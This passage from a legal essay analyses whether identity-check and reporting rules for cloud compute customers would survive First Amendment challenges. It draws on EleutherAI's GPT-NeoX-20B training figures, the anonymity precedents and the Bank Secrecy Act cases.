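Eleven programmers who know one another only by screen names train a small model to detect political censorship on social media. The group has no bank account or membership list. One of them opens a cloud account with her own credit card, and the others repay her in cryptocurrency. The cloud provider's file contains her legal name, along with the IP addresses and login times of everyone who uses the machines. With further records from internet providers, an investigator could probably identify most of the group.

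The government would describe this file as one woman's purchase of server time and note that the teenagers in *Stanglin* were not members of any organized association either. But the programmers share a project and a point of view, which the teenagers did not. The programmers' informality should not defeat their claim, because the Court in *Jaycees* considered how selective the chapters were only when it examined intimate association. Deciding who could sue would be harder. The NAACP could speak for its members partly because there was no doubt who they were.

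### EleutherAI and GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI began as a collective of this kind in July 2020, to make a public counterpart to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe an organization that existed entirely on a Discord chat server. Anyone could join, participants lived all over the world, and there was no formal membership. Most of the early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

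Its largest early model had 20 billion parameters. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, report that they trained it for 150,000 steps, each of which used 1,538 passages of 2,048 tokens. With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the calculation is:

tokens = 1,538 × 2,048 × 150,000 ≈ 4.72 × 10^11

operations ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (4.72 × 10^11) ≈ 5.7 × 10^22

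EleutherAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-NeoX-20B*, gives a more exact figure of about 20.55 billion parameters, which raises the total to 5.8 × 10^22. Either total is roughly 1/1,700 of a 10^26 threshold and a little over half of the 10^23 threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models. The same run would cost about $80,000 on H100 chips at $2 an hour and realistic efficiency.

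The team used 96 of Nvidia's A100 chips, an older model, with a combined speed of about 4% of the threshold in the export rule of November 2026. EleutherAI would therefore have fallen below every compute threshold in the American designs. A rule with no minimum size, like the identification program that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, would have applied to it when it opened an account. If other volunteer and advocacy groups work on a similar scale, reports on very large training runs will seldom expose them, and the identity check at sign-up is the bigger threat to their privacy.

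EleutherAI (2022) announced that the cloud company CoreWeave had provided the chips, and delayed the public download of the model by a week to thank its "compute donors". CoreWeave therefore supported the project as well as running the hardware. The Commerce proposal covered free trials, so it would probably have covered a donated account too. In that case, CoreWeave's customer file on EleutherAI would have documented CoreWeave's own contribution.

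Unlike the dancers in Dallas, EleutherAI also took positions on public questions. Black and colleagues argue that researchers outside a few large organizations need access to large models in order to study their dangers. They add that companies and governments are far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with such a model. A court would have had little trouble finding that EleutherAI was an expressive association.

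Even so, EleutherAI would have been a poor choice to bring a privacy case. Its paper on the model lists 17 authors and thanks four people at CoreWeave. Phang and colleagues list its other sponsors and say that it kept nearly all its channels open to everyone on the server. They contrast this with the research collectives BigScience, which worked in an invitation-only Slack workspace, and LAION, which did much of its research on a private Discord server. Contributors to a project that works in private have more to lose from an operator's access log.

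EleutherAI later set up a nonprofit so that it could employ full-time staff and plan longer projects, according to The NonProfit Times. Incorporation also helps with the legal problem, because a corporation can open an account and go to court in its own name. But its leaders lose some privacy, since tax-exempt organizations generally have to publish their directors' names.

### Foreign customers and the Americans around them

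Most compute rules target foreigners, many of whom have no First Amendment rights. Under a 2003 law, groups that accept certain American funds to fight HIV/AIDS abroad must have a policy opposing prostitution. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not impose this condition on American groups. The groups then sought the same protection for their foreign affiliates, but the Court ruled against them 5–3 in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020), usually called *AOSI*.

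Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution and that separately incorporated organizations are legally distinct from one another. The foreign affiliates therefore had no First Amendment rights, and the American groups could not "export" their own to them.

A church in Nairobi that rents an American server could not, on this view, rely on *NAACP v. Alabama*, even if the operator's report listed its whole congregation. Legal form also matters. If an American charity works in Kenya through a branch office, the cloud account belongs to an American organization with full rights, but a Kenyan corporation set up by the charity to do the same work has none. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that foreign governments often require groups to work through local affiliates. He also thought the majority had stated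 its rule about foreigners too absolutely, since the American groups had conceded the point and nobody had argued it. Lower courts are still likely to follow the rule as the majority stated it.

The Supreme Court said in *AOSI* that foreigners inside the United States, by contrast, "may enjoy certain constitutional rights". It cited, among other cases, *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which it had stopped the deportation of an Australian union leader accused of ties to the Communist Party. A French student in Boston could therefore make much the same claim as an American roommate. The student would also have less reason to object than a customer in Paris, because the Commerce proposal would treat the student as a U.S. person.

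An American subsidiary of a Chinese company could rely on the reasoning in *AOSI*, since a company incorporated in Delaware is legally distinct from its parent in Shenzhen. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that First Amendment scrutiny applied to a law aimed at a Chinese-owned platform, and upheld the law. The argument will seldom matter for compute rules, because most such subsidiaries are businesses with no members or donors to protect.

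Americans who work with foreign partners keep more of their rights than one might infer from *AOSI*. The groups in that case complained that the public would attribute their affiliates' statements to them. A report on a foreign customer could injure an American much more directly. If a donor in Ohio pays for the Nairobi church's server with a personal card, the operator's report would include the donor's payment details. The donor would be asserting their own right and would not need to extend it to the church.

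The government would answer that courts should defer to it on foreign affairs. It could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist organizations, even in peaceful dispute resolution. The Court took the Americans' own First Amendment claims seriously but gave considerable weight to the government's assessment of the danger. The argument for deference would be weaker for an ordinary foreign church, which is not a designated terrorist organization, but it would probably still carry some weight.

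*AOSI* does not support the government's case for identifying Americans only to confirm that they are not foreign. American operators presumably have many American customers, so the screening would collect information from many people with full constitutional rights in order to exempt them from the rest of the rule. An incorporated advocacy group would mainly have to show that the people who control it are American. But if the operator decided that the eleven programmers ran their project jointly, each of them might have to supply a legal name and proof of nationality.

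An American hobbyist who rents a server alone has no association to reveal and loses only the ability to use the machine without giving a name.

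## Anonymity, and whether identification deters people

How much a cloud customer's claim to anonymity is worth depends on who would learn the customer's name.

Cloud customers are anonymous to the public when readers cannot tell who is behind a website or a model. Compute rules would not end this directly, because operators do not publish their customer files. Customers are anonymous to the operator when they rent a machine without saying who they are. Most give this up when they pay by card, but some use cryptocurrency or a free trial. The identification program that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would end this anonymity for foreign customers, and probably for many Americans too. Customers remain anonymous to the government until an official obtains the operator's file, either by asking for it or because the operator must report a large training run.

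The Supreme Court's main decisions on anonymity concern people who were speaking to the public.

### Handbills, leaflets and doorsteps

Los Angeles once required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people who produced it and the people who had it distributed. A city court fined a man named Talley $10 for handing out leaflets that gave an organization's name, post office box and telephone number but did not name any individual. The leaflets urged a boycott of certain merchants, accusing them of selling goods from manufacturers that denied equal job opportunities to minorities.

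In *Talley v. California* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to hold void on its face a Los Angeles ordinance that required handbills to carry the names and addresses of the people responsible for them. Justice Black recalled that English authorities had hunted down people who wrote forbidden books, and that the Federalist Papers were published under a pseudonym. Citing *NAACP v. Alabama* and *Bates v. Little Rock*, he reasoned that here too, identification and fear of reprisal could deter peaceful discussion. The city said the ordinance helped it trace people responsible for fraud and libel, but the ordinance covered every handbill. The Court left open whether a narrower one would be valid.

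Justice Clark objected in dissent that Talley had not claimed that anyone would harm him, whereas the NAACP had proved reprisals against its members. The majority did not ask Talley for such proof. An anonymous speaker therefore had an easier case on this point than many groups did before *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* was decided.

The next major case was *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax at a school meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, but others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state elections commission fined her $100 for omitting her name from those. She died during the litigation, and the Supreme Court ruled for her estate.

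The Court treated an author's decision to stay anonymous like any other decision about what to include in a text. It called its test "exacting scrutiny", but it required narrow tailoring to an "overriding" state interest, which is more demanding than the test of the same name in *Bonta*. The Court found Ohio's interest in informing voters too weak, because readers learn little from the name of an author they don't know. Ohio's interest in preventing fraud and libel was stronger, but the state already punished false campaign statements directly, and the signature rule also covered truthful leaflets and those distributed months before a vote. The Court accepted that a more limited identification requirement might be justified.

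In the third case, people had to identify themselves to an official before they could speak. Stratton, an Ohio village of 278 residents, required anyone who wanted to promote a cause door to door to get a permit. The permit was free and the mayor's office apparently issued it routinely, but applicants had to give their name, home address and organization on a form that the public could inspect. Jehovah's Witnesses sued, and the Court let them argue on behalf of people who objected to giving their names, although they did not object themselves.

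In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Court struck down, 8–1, a village ordinance that required a permit for door-to-door canvassing. The Court noted that canvassers remain anonymous to residents who see their faces but don't know them. It also noted that some people refuse on religious grounds to ask permission to speak, and that someone who decides on a holiday to join a campaign could not get a permit that day. The Court found the ordinance so broad and so poorly matched to its aims that it did not need to choose a level of scrutiny.

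Parts of the Stratton opinion would help a government defend a compute rule. The Court suggested that the ordinance might have been acceptable if it had covered only commercial activities and requests for money. It also noted that nobody checked the names on the forms, so a criminal could register under a false one. A cloud identification program deals with commercial transactions and checks names, which makes it more useful against criminals than Stratton's form, but it also requires more documents from everyone else.

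### Why a buyer has a weaker claim than a speaker

The Los Angeles, Ohio and Stratton laws applied to people trying to persuade others, while a cloud identification rule applies to people buying a service, which they may use for payroll or backups. McIntyre wrote her leaflets on a home computer and paid a professional printer for extra copies. The Supreme Court protected her right to leave her name off the leaflets but did not consider whether Ohio could have required the printer to record who she was.

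Ohio relied on *Buckley v. Valeo*, which had approved reports of independent campaign spending. The Court replied that a signed leaflet reveals the author's thoughts on a controversial issue, while a report of spending "reveals far less information" and is less likely to provoke retaliation. An ordinary cloud bill reveals even less, because it shows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, while the campaign report at least connected the spender with a candidate.

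Some American history supports the buyer's side. Justice Thomas agreed with the result in *McIntyre* but relied on the practice of the founding period. Several disputes in that period concerned printers who knew an author's name and would not reveal it. In 1779 the upper house of New Jersey's legislature ordered the printer Isaac Collins to name the author of a satire on the governor. He refused, and the lower house supported him. In 1787 a Boston editor announced that he would print attacks on the proposed Constitution only if the writers left their names with him, which he would give to the public on request. Opponents of the Constitution condemned this as an assault on the freedom of the press.

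The Boston policy resembles a know-your-customer rule, since an intermediary would keep a name in case someone later wanted it. But it was a private editor's decision and concerned political articles. Thomas also wrote only for himself. His evidence would be most useful to a customer who rents a server to publish anonymous criticism of officials, and much less useful to one who wants to keep a business project quiet.

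A rule about equipment can violate the First Amendment if it singles out people who use that equipment to speak. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on ink and paper that only a few large newspapers had to pay. But in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it saw no First Amendment problem in closing a bookstore whose premises were used for prostitution. A rule for all cloud accounts is closer to *Arcara*. For laws that mainly regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally, the Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a test close to rational basis (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

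The analysis would change if courts held that training a model is expression. A rule that covered only training runs would then more closely resemble the tax on ink and paper, and the government would probably have to satisfy at least intermediate scrutiny. If the rule depended on what content the model could produce, a court might apply strict scrutiny. The customer would still have to explain why training requires anonymity, because a right to produce a work does not automatically include a right to buy the equipment without giving a name.

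### Reporting screen names to the police

A California case is closer to compute rules because it concerned information that people had to give to the government. In 2012 voters approved a measure that required registered sex offenders to give police a list of their "Internet identifiers", such as email addresses and screen names, and of their internet service providers. They had to report any change in writing within 24 hours, and failing to do so was a crime. Two of the plaintiffs had committed their offenses more than 20 years earlier and had completed probation and parole.

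A federal district court blocked the measure before trial, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that order in *Doe v. Harris* (2014). The appeals court held that people who have completed their sentences have full First Amendment rights. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the measure applied regardless of what people said. Fighting human trafficking and sexual exploitation was plainly a legitimate aim, but the court found three faults in how California pursued it.

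- The measure was unclear about what people had to report. One provision referred to identifiers they had used, while another included any they had merely set up. People might report too much or avoid the internet to be safe.
- Police could release the information to the public whenever they thought it "necessary to ensure the public safety", a standard too vague to restrain them.
- The 24-hour deadline was burdensome, and it applied to every registrant and every website, whatever the offense and however unlikely the site was to be used for crime.

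The second fault shows that anonymity from the public can depend on anonymity from the police. These people did not have to sign their comments, but the police could later reveal who had written them. The Ninth Circuit held that fear of exposure deters speech even if the police behave responsibly. It contrasted California's measure with a similar Utah law that the Tenth Circuit had upheld in *Doe v. Shurtleff* (2010). Utah let officials use the identifiers only to investigate kidnapping and sex crimes, and share them only with other law enforcement agencies.

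The 2024 Commerce proposal has a version of the first fault, because the department left the technical conditions for a reportable training run to later rules. Whether it would also have the second fault would depend on how the government limited the use and sharing of the reports. The proposal does better on timing, since operators would have 15 days to report.

*Harris* has limits as a precedent for cloud customers. The Ninth Circuit distinguished *Arcara* because California's measure targeted people when they communicated online. The district court had tried to exclude identifiers used only for shopping or reading. Customers often use cloud accounts only for business, so a court could find that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning does not apply. The Ninth Circuit also declined to decide the plaintiffs' separate freedom-of-association claim, and its ruling was preliminary. The case went back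 to the district court, where the judge held a case management conference in April 2015, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Harris*.

### Proving one's age online

The government's best recent precedent on identity checks is *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). The case concerned a 2023 Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with government identification or transaction records, and the site may hire another company to check. A site that does not comply faces penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if a minor sees the material as a result. At least 21 other states had similar laws.

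The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3. Justice Thomas reasoned in four steps.

1. States may keep minors from seeing material that is obscene for them, although adults have a right to see it.
2. A power to set an age limit includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age. Stores have long done this for alcohol, tobacco and sexual magazines.
3. Adults therefore have no First Amendment right to avoid the check. It does burden their access to protected material, but only incidentally.
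4. An incidental burden calls for intermediate scrutiny. Texas met that test because its interest was important and it required methods that many websites already used. It did not have to choose the least restrictive means.

A government defending a compute rule would say that checking identity is likewise the ordinary way to enforce export controls and sanctions. If the United States may forbid a company to supply chips to a listed Chinese firm, the company has to be able to find out who its customer is. The argument is persuasive for customers the law restricts but less so for the many it doesn't, although Texas also checks every adult to exclude children.

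*Paxton* would be less useful to the government if a court treated training as speech. The Supreme Court explained in a footnote that its distinction between banning speech and burdening it matters only for speech that the First Amendment partly protects. For fully protected speech, a burden receives the same scrutiny as a ban. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* criticizes the decision for allowing bans and burdens to receive different scrutiny, and describes its two main holdings as hard to reconcile. Lower courts must still follow both holdings, but the footnote gives a judge a reason to confine them to sexual material.

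The Texas law also requires less than a cloud identification program would. A website has to establish only that a visitor is over 18, and it may not keep the identifying information. The Commerce proposal would require operators to identify foreign customers and keep the records. A customer could accept everything *Paxton* says about showing identification and still object to the operator keeping a record of it.

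### When courts unmask anonymous internet users

In civil lawsuits, courts have worked out a way to protect users' anonymity even when an internet company knows who they are or can trace them. Usually, a person or business wants to sue over an anonymous post and asks the company for the author's name.

*Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001) is a leading example. Dendrite, a software company, wanted to identify people who had criticized it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court set out what a plaintiff must do before a judge orders disclosure:

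- try to notify the anonymous author, for instance with a message on the same board, and allow time to respond
- identify the exact statements that it considers unlawful
- produce enough evidence to support each element of its claim.

If the plaintiff does all this, the judge weighs the author's right to speak anonymously against the strength of the plaintiff's case and its need for the name. Dendrite failed because it had not shown that posts by the user called John Doe No. 3 had harmed it.

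Delaware's supreme court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). A town councilman wanted to know who had insulted him on a local blog. The court required a plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous author and to have enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, a request to end a case before trial because the other side lacks proof. It dropped the separate balancing step because it thought the evidence requirement already protected the author. The councilman lost because a reasonable reader would have taken the posts as opinion.

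A compute rule could use a similar procedure. The operator would keep the customer's name, and an agency would have to show a judge why it needed it. Customers still wouldn't be anonymous to the operator, but their names wouldn't be sent to the government merely because they rented many chips.

The comparison is imperfect because *Dendrite* and *Cahill* concern private plaintiffs whose lawsuits can usually wait a few weeks. Notifying the customer could prompt a foreign intelligence service to move its work to another operator. A judge could still examine the evidence without telling the customer, but nobody would then argue the customer's side. The procedure also depends on the government already suspecting someone, whereas a reporting rule for large training runs is meant to reveal projects officials have never heard of.

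### Evidence that surveillance deters people

The court decisions on anonymity rest mostly on history and common-sense assumptions about fear. Researchers have tried to measure whether surveillance deters people, often by treating the June 2013 disclosures about the US National Security Agency as a natural experiment. People suddenly learned that the government might be watching what they did online, so a change in their behavior could be evidence of deterrence.

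Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined monthly traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney took the subjects from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Traffic had been rising before June 2013, when the press began reporting Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance. It then fell sharply, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the comparison, and the trend turned downward. The lasting change matters because a brief fall might only have reflected the news coverage.

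Individual readers in the study could not be identified or asked why they stayed away. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with events, and comparisons with other articles only partly correct for this.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries over the same period. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble, then compared changes in search volume. Searches for terms that raters thought might cause trouble with the US government fell after the disclosures. In some countries outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive subjects. The data came from Google Trends, which gives relative search volumes instead of counts of people, so they could not tell how many users changed their habits.

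Both studies are about fear of being watched, since people can read an article or run a search without showing identification. Research on age checks addresses identification more directly. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues compared search data from US states that had adopted age-verification laws with a weighted combination of other states. Searches for the largest pornography site that complied with the laws fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by about 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by about 24%.

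These figures suggest that many people would rather change websites than prove their age. But the compliant site, Pornhub, had blocked visitors from most of the affected states instead of checking their documents, so the fall doesn't measure only people's reluctance to identify themselves. People may also be more embarrassed about pornography than about renting a server.

None of these studies covers cloud customers who train models. Such customers may be harder to deter, because most are businesses that already give their names to suppliers. Volunteers who use pseudonyms and people who work on politically sensitive subjects might be easier to deter. An operator could test this by introducing identity checks in one country before another and comparing how many people abandon sign-up in each. It would also have to find out why they left, since some will dislike forms and others will be the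 criminals the checks are meant to stop.

The lack of direct evidence that identification deters cloud customers would matter most when a court weighs the actual burden of a rule. A study of Wikipedia readers would only weakly support such a claim, and testimony from people who had closed their cloud accounts would be much stronger evidence.

### Leaks of identity records

People who trust the government may still hesitate to hand over a passport if they expect someone to steal the copy. Several breaches have exposed records that companies collected to verify identity or age.

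| Organization | Year disclosed | People affected | What the thieves could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Communications, South Korea | 2011 | About 35 million | Names, contact details and national registration numbers |
| Coinbase | 2025 | 69,461 | Names, addresses and images of identity documents, among other data |
| Discord | 2025 | About 70,000 | Photographs of government identification |

The Coinbase case most closely resembles a cloud identification program, because cryptocurrency exchanges in the United States must identify their customers under the Bank Secrecy Act. Criminals bribed overseas support workers to copy the records. Encryption offers little protection against an employee who is allowed to open the file. At Discord, a messaging service, the photographs came from users who had disputed decisions about their age, and the breach occurred through an outside customer support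 company.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments. After thieves stole user data from SK Communications, which ran two of the country's most popular sites, critics argued that the law encouraged companies to accumulate dangerous amounts of personal data. The law was not responsible for everything the thieves took, because websites had also collected resident registration numbers for their own reasons. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012.

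The totals don't show how likely any particular customer's record is to leak, and large cloud operators may protect their files better than these companies did. Past leaks can still affect a lawsuit, as California's leaks of donor files did in *Bonta*. Under the Commerce proposal, foreign resellers would also hold identity records, so customers' details would be spread across many companies with different security standards.

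Operators could reduce the danger by checking a document and then deleting the copy. The proposal would allow this but still require them to keep the rest of the customer's file.

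## The Bank Secrecy Act cases and later financial registers

For more than fifty years, banks in the United States have had to identify their customers and report some transactions to the government. The Supreme Court upheld the original rules in 1974, and a government defending a know-your-customer rule for cloud compute would almost certainly cite that decision. The decision may help the government less on freedom of association, because the Court postponed that question and lower courts later gave political groups some protection.

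### What the Bank Secrecy Act required

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in October 1970. Some large banks had stopped photographing their customers' checks, which deprived investigators of evidence, and Americans were using banks in countries with strict secrecy laws to evade taxes and other laws. The Act let the Secretary of the Treasury require records and reports with "a high degree of usefulness" in criminal, tax or regulatory investigations. No one could be penalized under the Act until the Secretary wrote regulations.

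The U.S. Supreme Court described those regulations in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Banks had to record the identity and taxpayer number of anyone with a financial interest in a new account. They also had to copy account statements, most checks for more than $100, instructions to send more than $10,000 abroad and certain other documents, and generally keep the copies for five years. The Treasury had originally wanted a copy of almost every check. An official estimated that the $100 minimum exempted 90% of personal checks.

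These records stayed at the bank. The regulations gave officials no new right to see them except to check that banks complied, so an investigator who wanted a customer's checks had to use a subpoena or other existing legal process.

Banks had to report far fewer transactions to the government. They told the IRS about any cash deposit, withdrawal or exchange of more than $10,000, unless it was normal for an established customer's business. The report gave the name, address, occupation and Social Security number of the person who handled the cash, and similar details about anyone that person was acting for. Customers had to report moving more than $5,000 in cash or similar instruments across the border, and declare foreign accounts on their tax returns. Other federal agencies could get these reports by writing to the Treasury, without going to a judge.

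The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud operators has much the same structure. Operators would keep files on many customers and report a few large training runs to the government. But the Court did not review suspicious-activity reports or customer identification programs in 1974, because Congress added them to bank regulation later.

### Why the banks lost

In June 1972 a national bank, California's bankers' association, several bank customers and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued to stop the rules. A district court upheld the record-keeping rules and the foreign reports but blocked the domestic cash reports, because it thought the Act was broad enough to let the Treasury demand the details of virtually every transaction in the country.

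The U.S. Supreme Court upheld all the rules, 6–3. Justice Rehnquist wrote for the majority that judges must assess the regulations the Treasury had issued, whatever else the Act might have allowed. During the lawsuit the Treasury had deleted a provision that let the Secretary impose extra reporting requirements by written order, and the Court considered the regulations without it. The 2024 compute proposal would give a similar power to the Commerce Department, which could follow up a report with further questions on subjects the proposal does not limit. A court therefore could not assume that the initial report was all an operator would have to disclose.

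The banks argued that the record-keeping rules violated due process by burdening them unreasonably and making them government agents who watched their own customers. Rehnquist answered that employers, brokers and corporations already had to report payments to other people. He added that a bank is a party to every check drawn on it, so it cannot claim to be a bystander. He also rejected the objection to the cost. Bank of America, which had a net income of more than $178 million, had spent $392,000 on the microfilming rules in 1971.

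The banks also objected to the cash reports under the Fourth Amendment. The Court applied a lenient test, under which an agency may demand information from a business if the demand is within its authority, is not too indefinite and seeks reasonably relevant facts. The reports concerned unusually large cash transactions, and the banks already knew most of the information required. The Court found that any information the banks had to request from customers solely for the government was "sufficiently described and limited in nature".

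The same reasoning would apply to an operator, which is a party to the rental contract and already knows what it has billed. It could object more plausibly to reporting a customer's security incidents over the previous four years, because it normally has no part in them and no business reason to ask about them.

*Shultz* offers little help to an operator that wants to defend its customers' privacy. The bankers' association claimed that the rules violated depositors' First Amendment right to privacy and anonymity. The Court expressed "serious doubt" that the association could bring its claims. It let the association stay in the case only because another plaintiff, a bank, clearly could sue on the issues that concerned banks.

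### Why the depositors lost

The depositors argued that when the law required a bank to copy their checks, the bank was seizing their papers for the government. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the bank was a party to the transactions and the record-keeping rules did not require it to show the copies to anyone.

None of the depositors could challenge the domestic cash reports, because none had alleged a cash transaction of more than $10,000. The Court said it was not implying that someone who had made one would win. It also declined to decide whether banks must tell customers about a report, because the people with an interest in being told lacked standing to raise the question.

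Several depositors did have foreign accounts, and one regularly sent more than $5,000 abroad. The Court therefore considered the foreign reports and upheld them against the Fourth Amendment challenge. It reasoned that Congress has broad power over foreign commerce and that the reports covered only commercial transactions across national borders. It dismissed the depositors' Fifth Amendment self-incrimination claims as premature.

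The ruling on foreign reports is the part of *Shultz* closest to the Commerce proposal, which requires reports only on foreign customers' training runs. The ruling on standing could also make it hard for a small volunteer collective that will never train a reportable model to challenge the reporting duty. The collective could more easily challenge the identity check at sign-up, which affects everyone who opens an account, just as the Court let any depositor challenge the record-keeping rules.

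### The ACLU's argument from NAACP v. Alabama

The ACLU sued as a bank customer and on behalf of members who had bank accounts. It argued that officials could use its bank records to identify its members and contributors, even though Alabama had not been allowed to identify the NAACP's members by demanding its membership lists.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that an organization may defend its members' privacy, but said that under *NAACP v. Alabama* and later cases, a strong enough government interest could outweigh the members' interest in confidentiality. In each of those cases, officials had issued a subpoena or summons. Nobody had asked for the ACLU's records, so the Court had no demand to weigh and called the claim "premature." It thought that records held by a bank threatened association much less than the Army's collection of information about civilians, which it had declined to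 review in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972).

The ACLU had anticipated this answer. It pointed out that a bank might obey a subpoena without telling the customer, and that many banks informally let investigators look at records despite their own policies. The ACLU might therefore learn of a request only after its records had been disclosed. The Court replied that there was no evidence of any attempt to obtain the ACLU's records, and gave no opinion on whether the Constitution would require notice.

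*Shultz* decided when an organization may bring an associational claim over bank records but left open whether the claim would succeed. The government could cite the decision to defend a rule that only required cloud operators to keep files. *First Choice v. Davenport* (2026) made it easier to sue before handing over donors' names, but in that case an official had already demanded them. The government would find it harder to call a claim premature if a compute rule required operators to report customers automatically, because the rule itself would demand the information.

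### Powell's limit and the dissents

Justice Powell joined the majority but also wrote a concurrence, which Justice Blackmun joined. Powell accepted the cash reports because the Treasury had limited them to transactions of more than $10,000. He warned that a "significant extension" of reporting would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions", because "[f]inancial transactions can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs." He was especially concerned that officials could obtain the reports without a judge's approval. Two years later, in *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Court adopted his observation about what financial records reveal.

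Powell's warning carries more weight than most concurring opinions, because the government would have lost 5–4 if he and Blackmun had voted the other way. But he did not say how low the reporting threshold could go or how much information a report could require. He discussed privacy in general and did not propose a test for associational claims.

Justice Douglas would have struck down the record-keeping rules too. "In a sense a person is defined by the checks he writes," he argued, because they reveal his doctors, creditors, political allies and religious ties. He called it "sheer nonsense" to suppose that every citizen's bank records were highly useful to investigators, and noted that reports from bookstores and hardware stores would be useful as well. Compute rules extend the same kind of duty to another kind of supplier, which is roughly what he feared, though a cloud bill reveals much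 less about most customers than a year of checks does.

Justice Brennan objected mainly to the vague and very broad power that Congress had given the Secretary, because violating the Secretary's rules was a crime.

Justice Marshall thought it unrealistic to treat banks' recordkeeping as separate from the government's access to the records. A Justice Department official had told a Senate subcommittee in 1972 that the FBI saw bank records without legal process "with some degree of frequency". Marshall also rejected the majority's treatment of the ACLU's claim. He predicted that courts would call depositors' Fourth Amendment claims "premature until such time as they can be deemed too late".

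### United States v. Miller

Marshall's prediction came true two years later. In January 1973 firefighters in Kathleen, Georgia, found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey in a burning warehouse that Mitch Miller rented. Federal agents took grand jury subpoenas to his two banks, and the banks let them copy his checks and other records without telling him. Miller asked the trial court to exclude the records, arguing that the subpoenas were defective, but the court refused and a jury convicted him.

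In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a depositor had no Fourth Amendment interest in his bank records. The records belonged to the banks and contained only information he had voluntarily given them and exposed to their employees. The Court reasoned that a depositor takes the risk that the bank will pass the information on, even if he expected the bank to use it for a limited purpose. The Bank Secrecy Act's requirement that banks keep the copies did not change the result. *Miller* is one of the foundations of the third-party doctrine, which the Court later limited in *Carpenter v. United States*.

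A depositor like Miller therefore could not object when the bank made the copies, because nobody had asked for them, or when agents obtained them, because they belonged to the bank. Powell wrote the majority opinion in *Miller*, and in its sixth footnote he set out what the Court was not deciding:

- Miller had not claimed that the subpoenas violated his First Amendment rights.
- The case did not involve a "blanket reporting requirement" like the campaign-finance rules in *Buckley*.
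- Nobody alleged an improper inquiry into protected associations.
- Agents had used narrowly directed subpoenas, so the Court did not have to consider a wide-ranging inquiry left to officials' discretion.

A duty to report every large training run by a foreign customer would be a blanket reporting requirement. Because the footnote in *Miller* distinguishes such requirements, the government cannot cite *Miller* as though the Court had already rejected a cloud customer's associational claim. The duty could still be constitutional, since the Court upheld the reporting requirement it considered in *Buckley*.

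### When bank records expose a political group

Several groups made the First Amendment claim that Miller had not. The earliest of these cases predates the Bank Secrecy Act.

In 1966 Arkansas Republicans won the governorship for the first time since Reconstruction. A local prosecutor then investigated whether they had bought votes. He had found small checks from a party account that, on their face, paid for campaign work such as knocking on doors to get out the vote. He subpoenaed all the account's records from both the party and its bank. The records would have identified contributors throughout the state and shown how much each had given.

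The Arkansas Supreme Court temporarily protected the party's own copy but ordered the bank to produce its records, which contained essentially the same information. The party then went to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, where three judges, including the future Justice Blackmun, stopped the prosecutor from obtaining the contributors' names and the amounts they gave (*Pollard v. Roberts*, 1968). The judges reasoned that someone investigating vote buying needs to know how the party spent its money, which a list of all contributors would not generally show. They acknowledged that there was no evidence of reprisals against contributors but thought it "naive" to ignore the risk.

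The court in *Pollard* also let the party protect its contributors even though the records belonged to the bank. A depositor ordinarily cannot stop a bank from obeying a subpoena, but the contributors could not go to court themselves without giving up their anonymity. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in one sentence in *Roberts v. Pollard* (1968). An affirmance without an opinion binds lower courts on the result but does not endorse all the reasoning.

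*Pollard* also contains a passage that would help the government. The court said that a statute of general application, which the public knows about in advance, is "quite different" from a single prosecutor's demand. A compute rule would apply generally, and customers could read it before renting anything. Since *Bonta*, though, even a general rule must be narrowly tailored, at least when it requires lists of supporters.

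A political group fared less well in a case from the Vietnam War era. The United States Servicemen's Fund ran coffeehouses near military bases and supported underground newspapers that opposed the war. In 1970 a Senate subcommittee on internal security subpoenaed the fund's bank for all of the fund's records. The fund said it depended entirely on private contributions and would lose many of them if its donors' names came out. A federal appeals court agreed that disclosure would violate the fund's rights and noted that the subpoena alone had reduced contributions.

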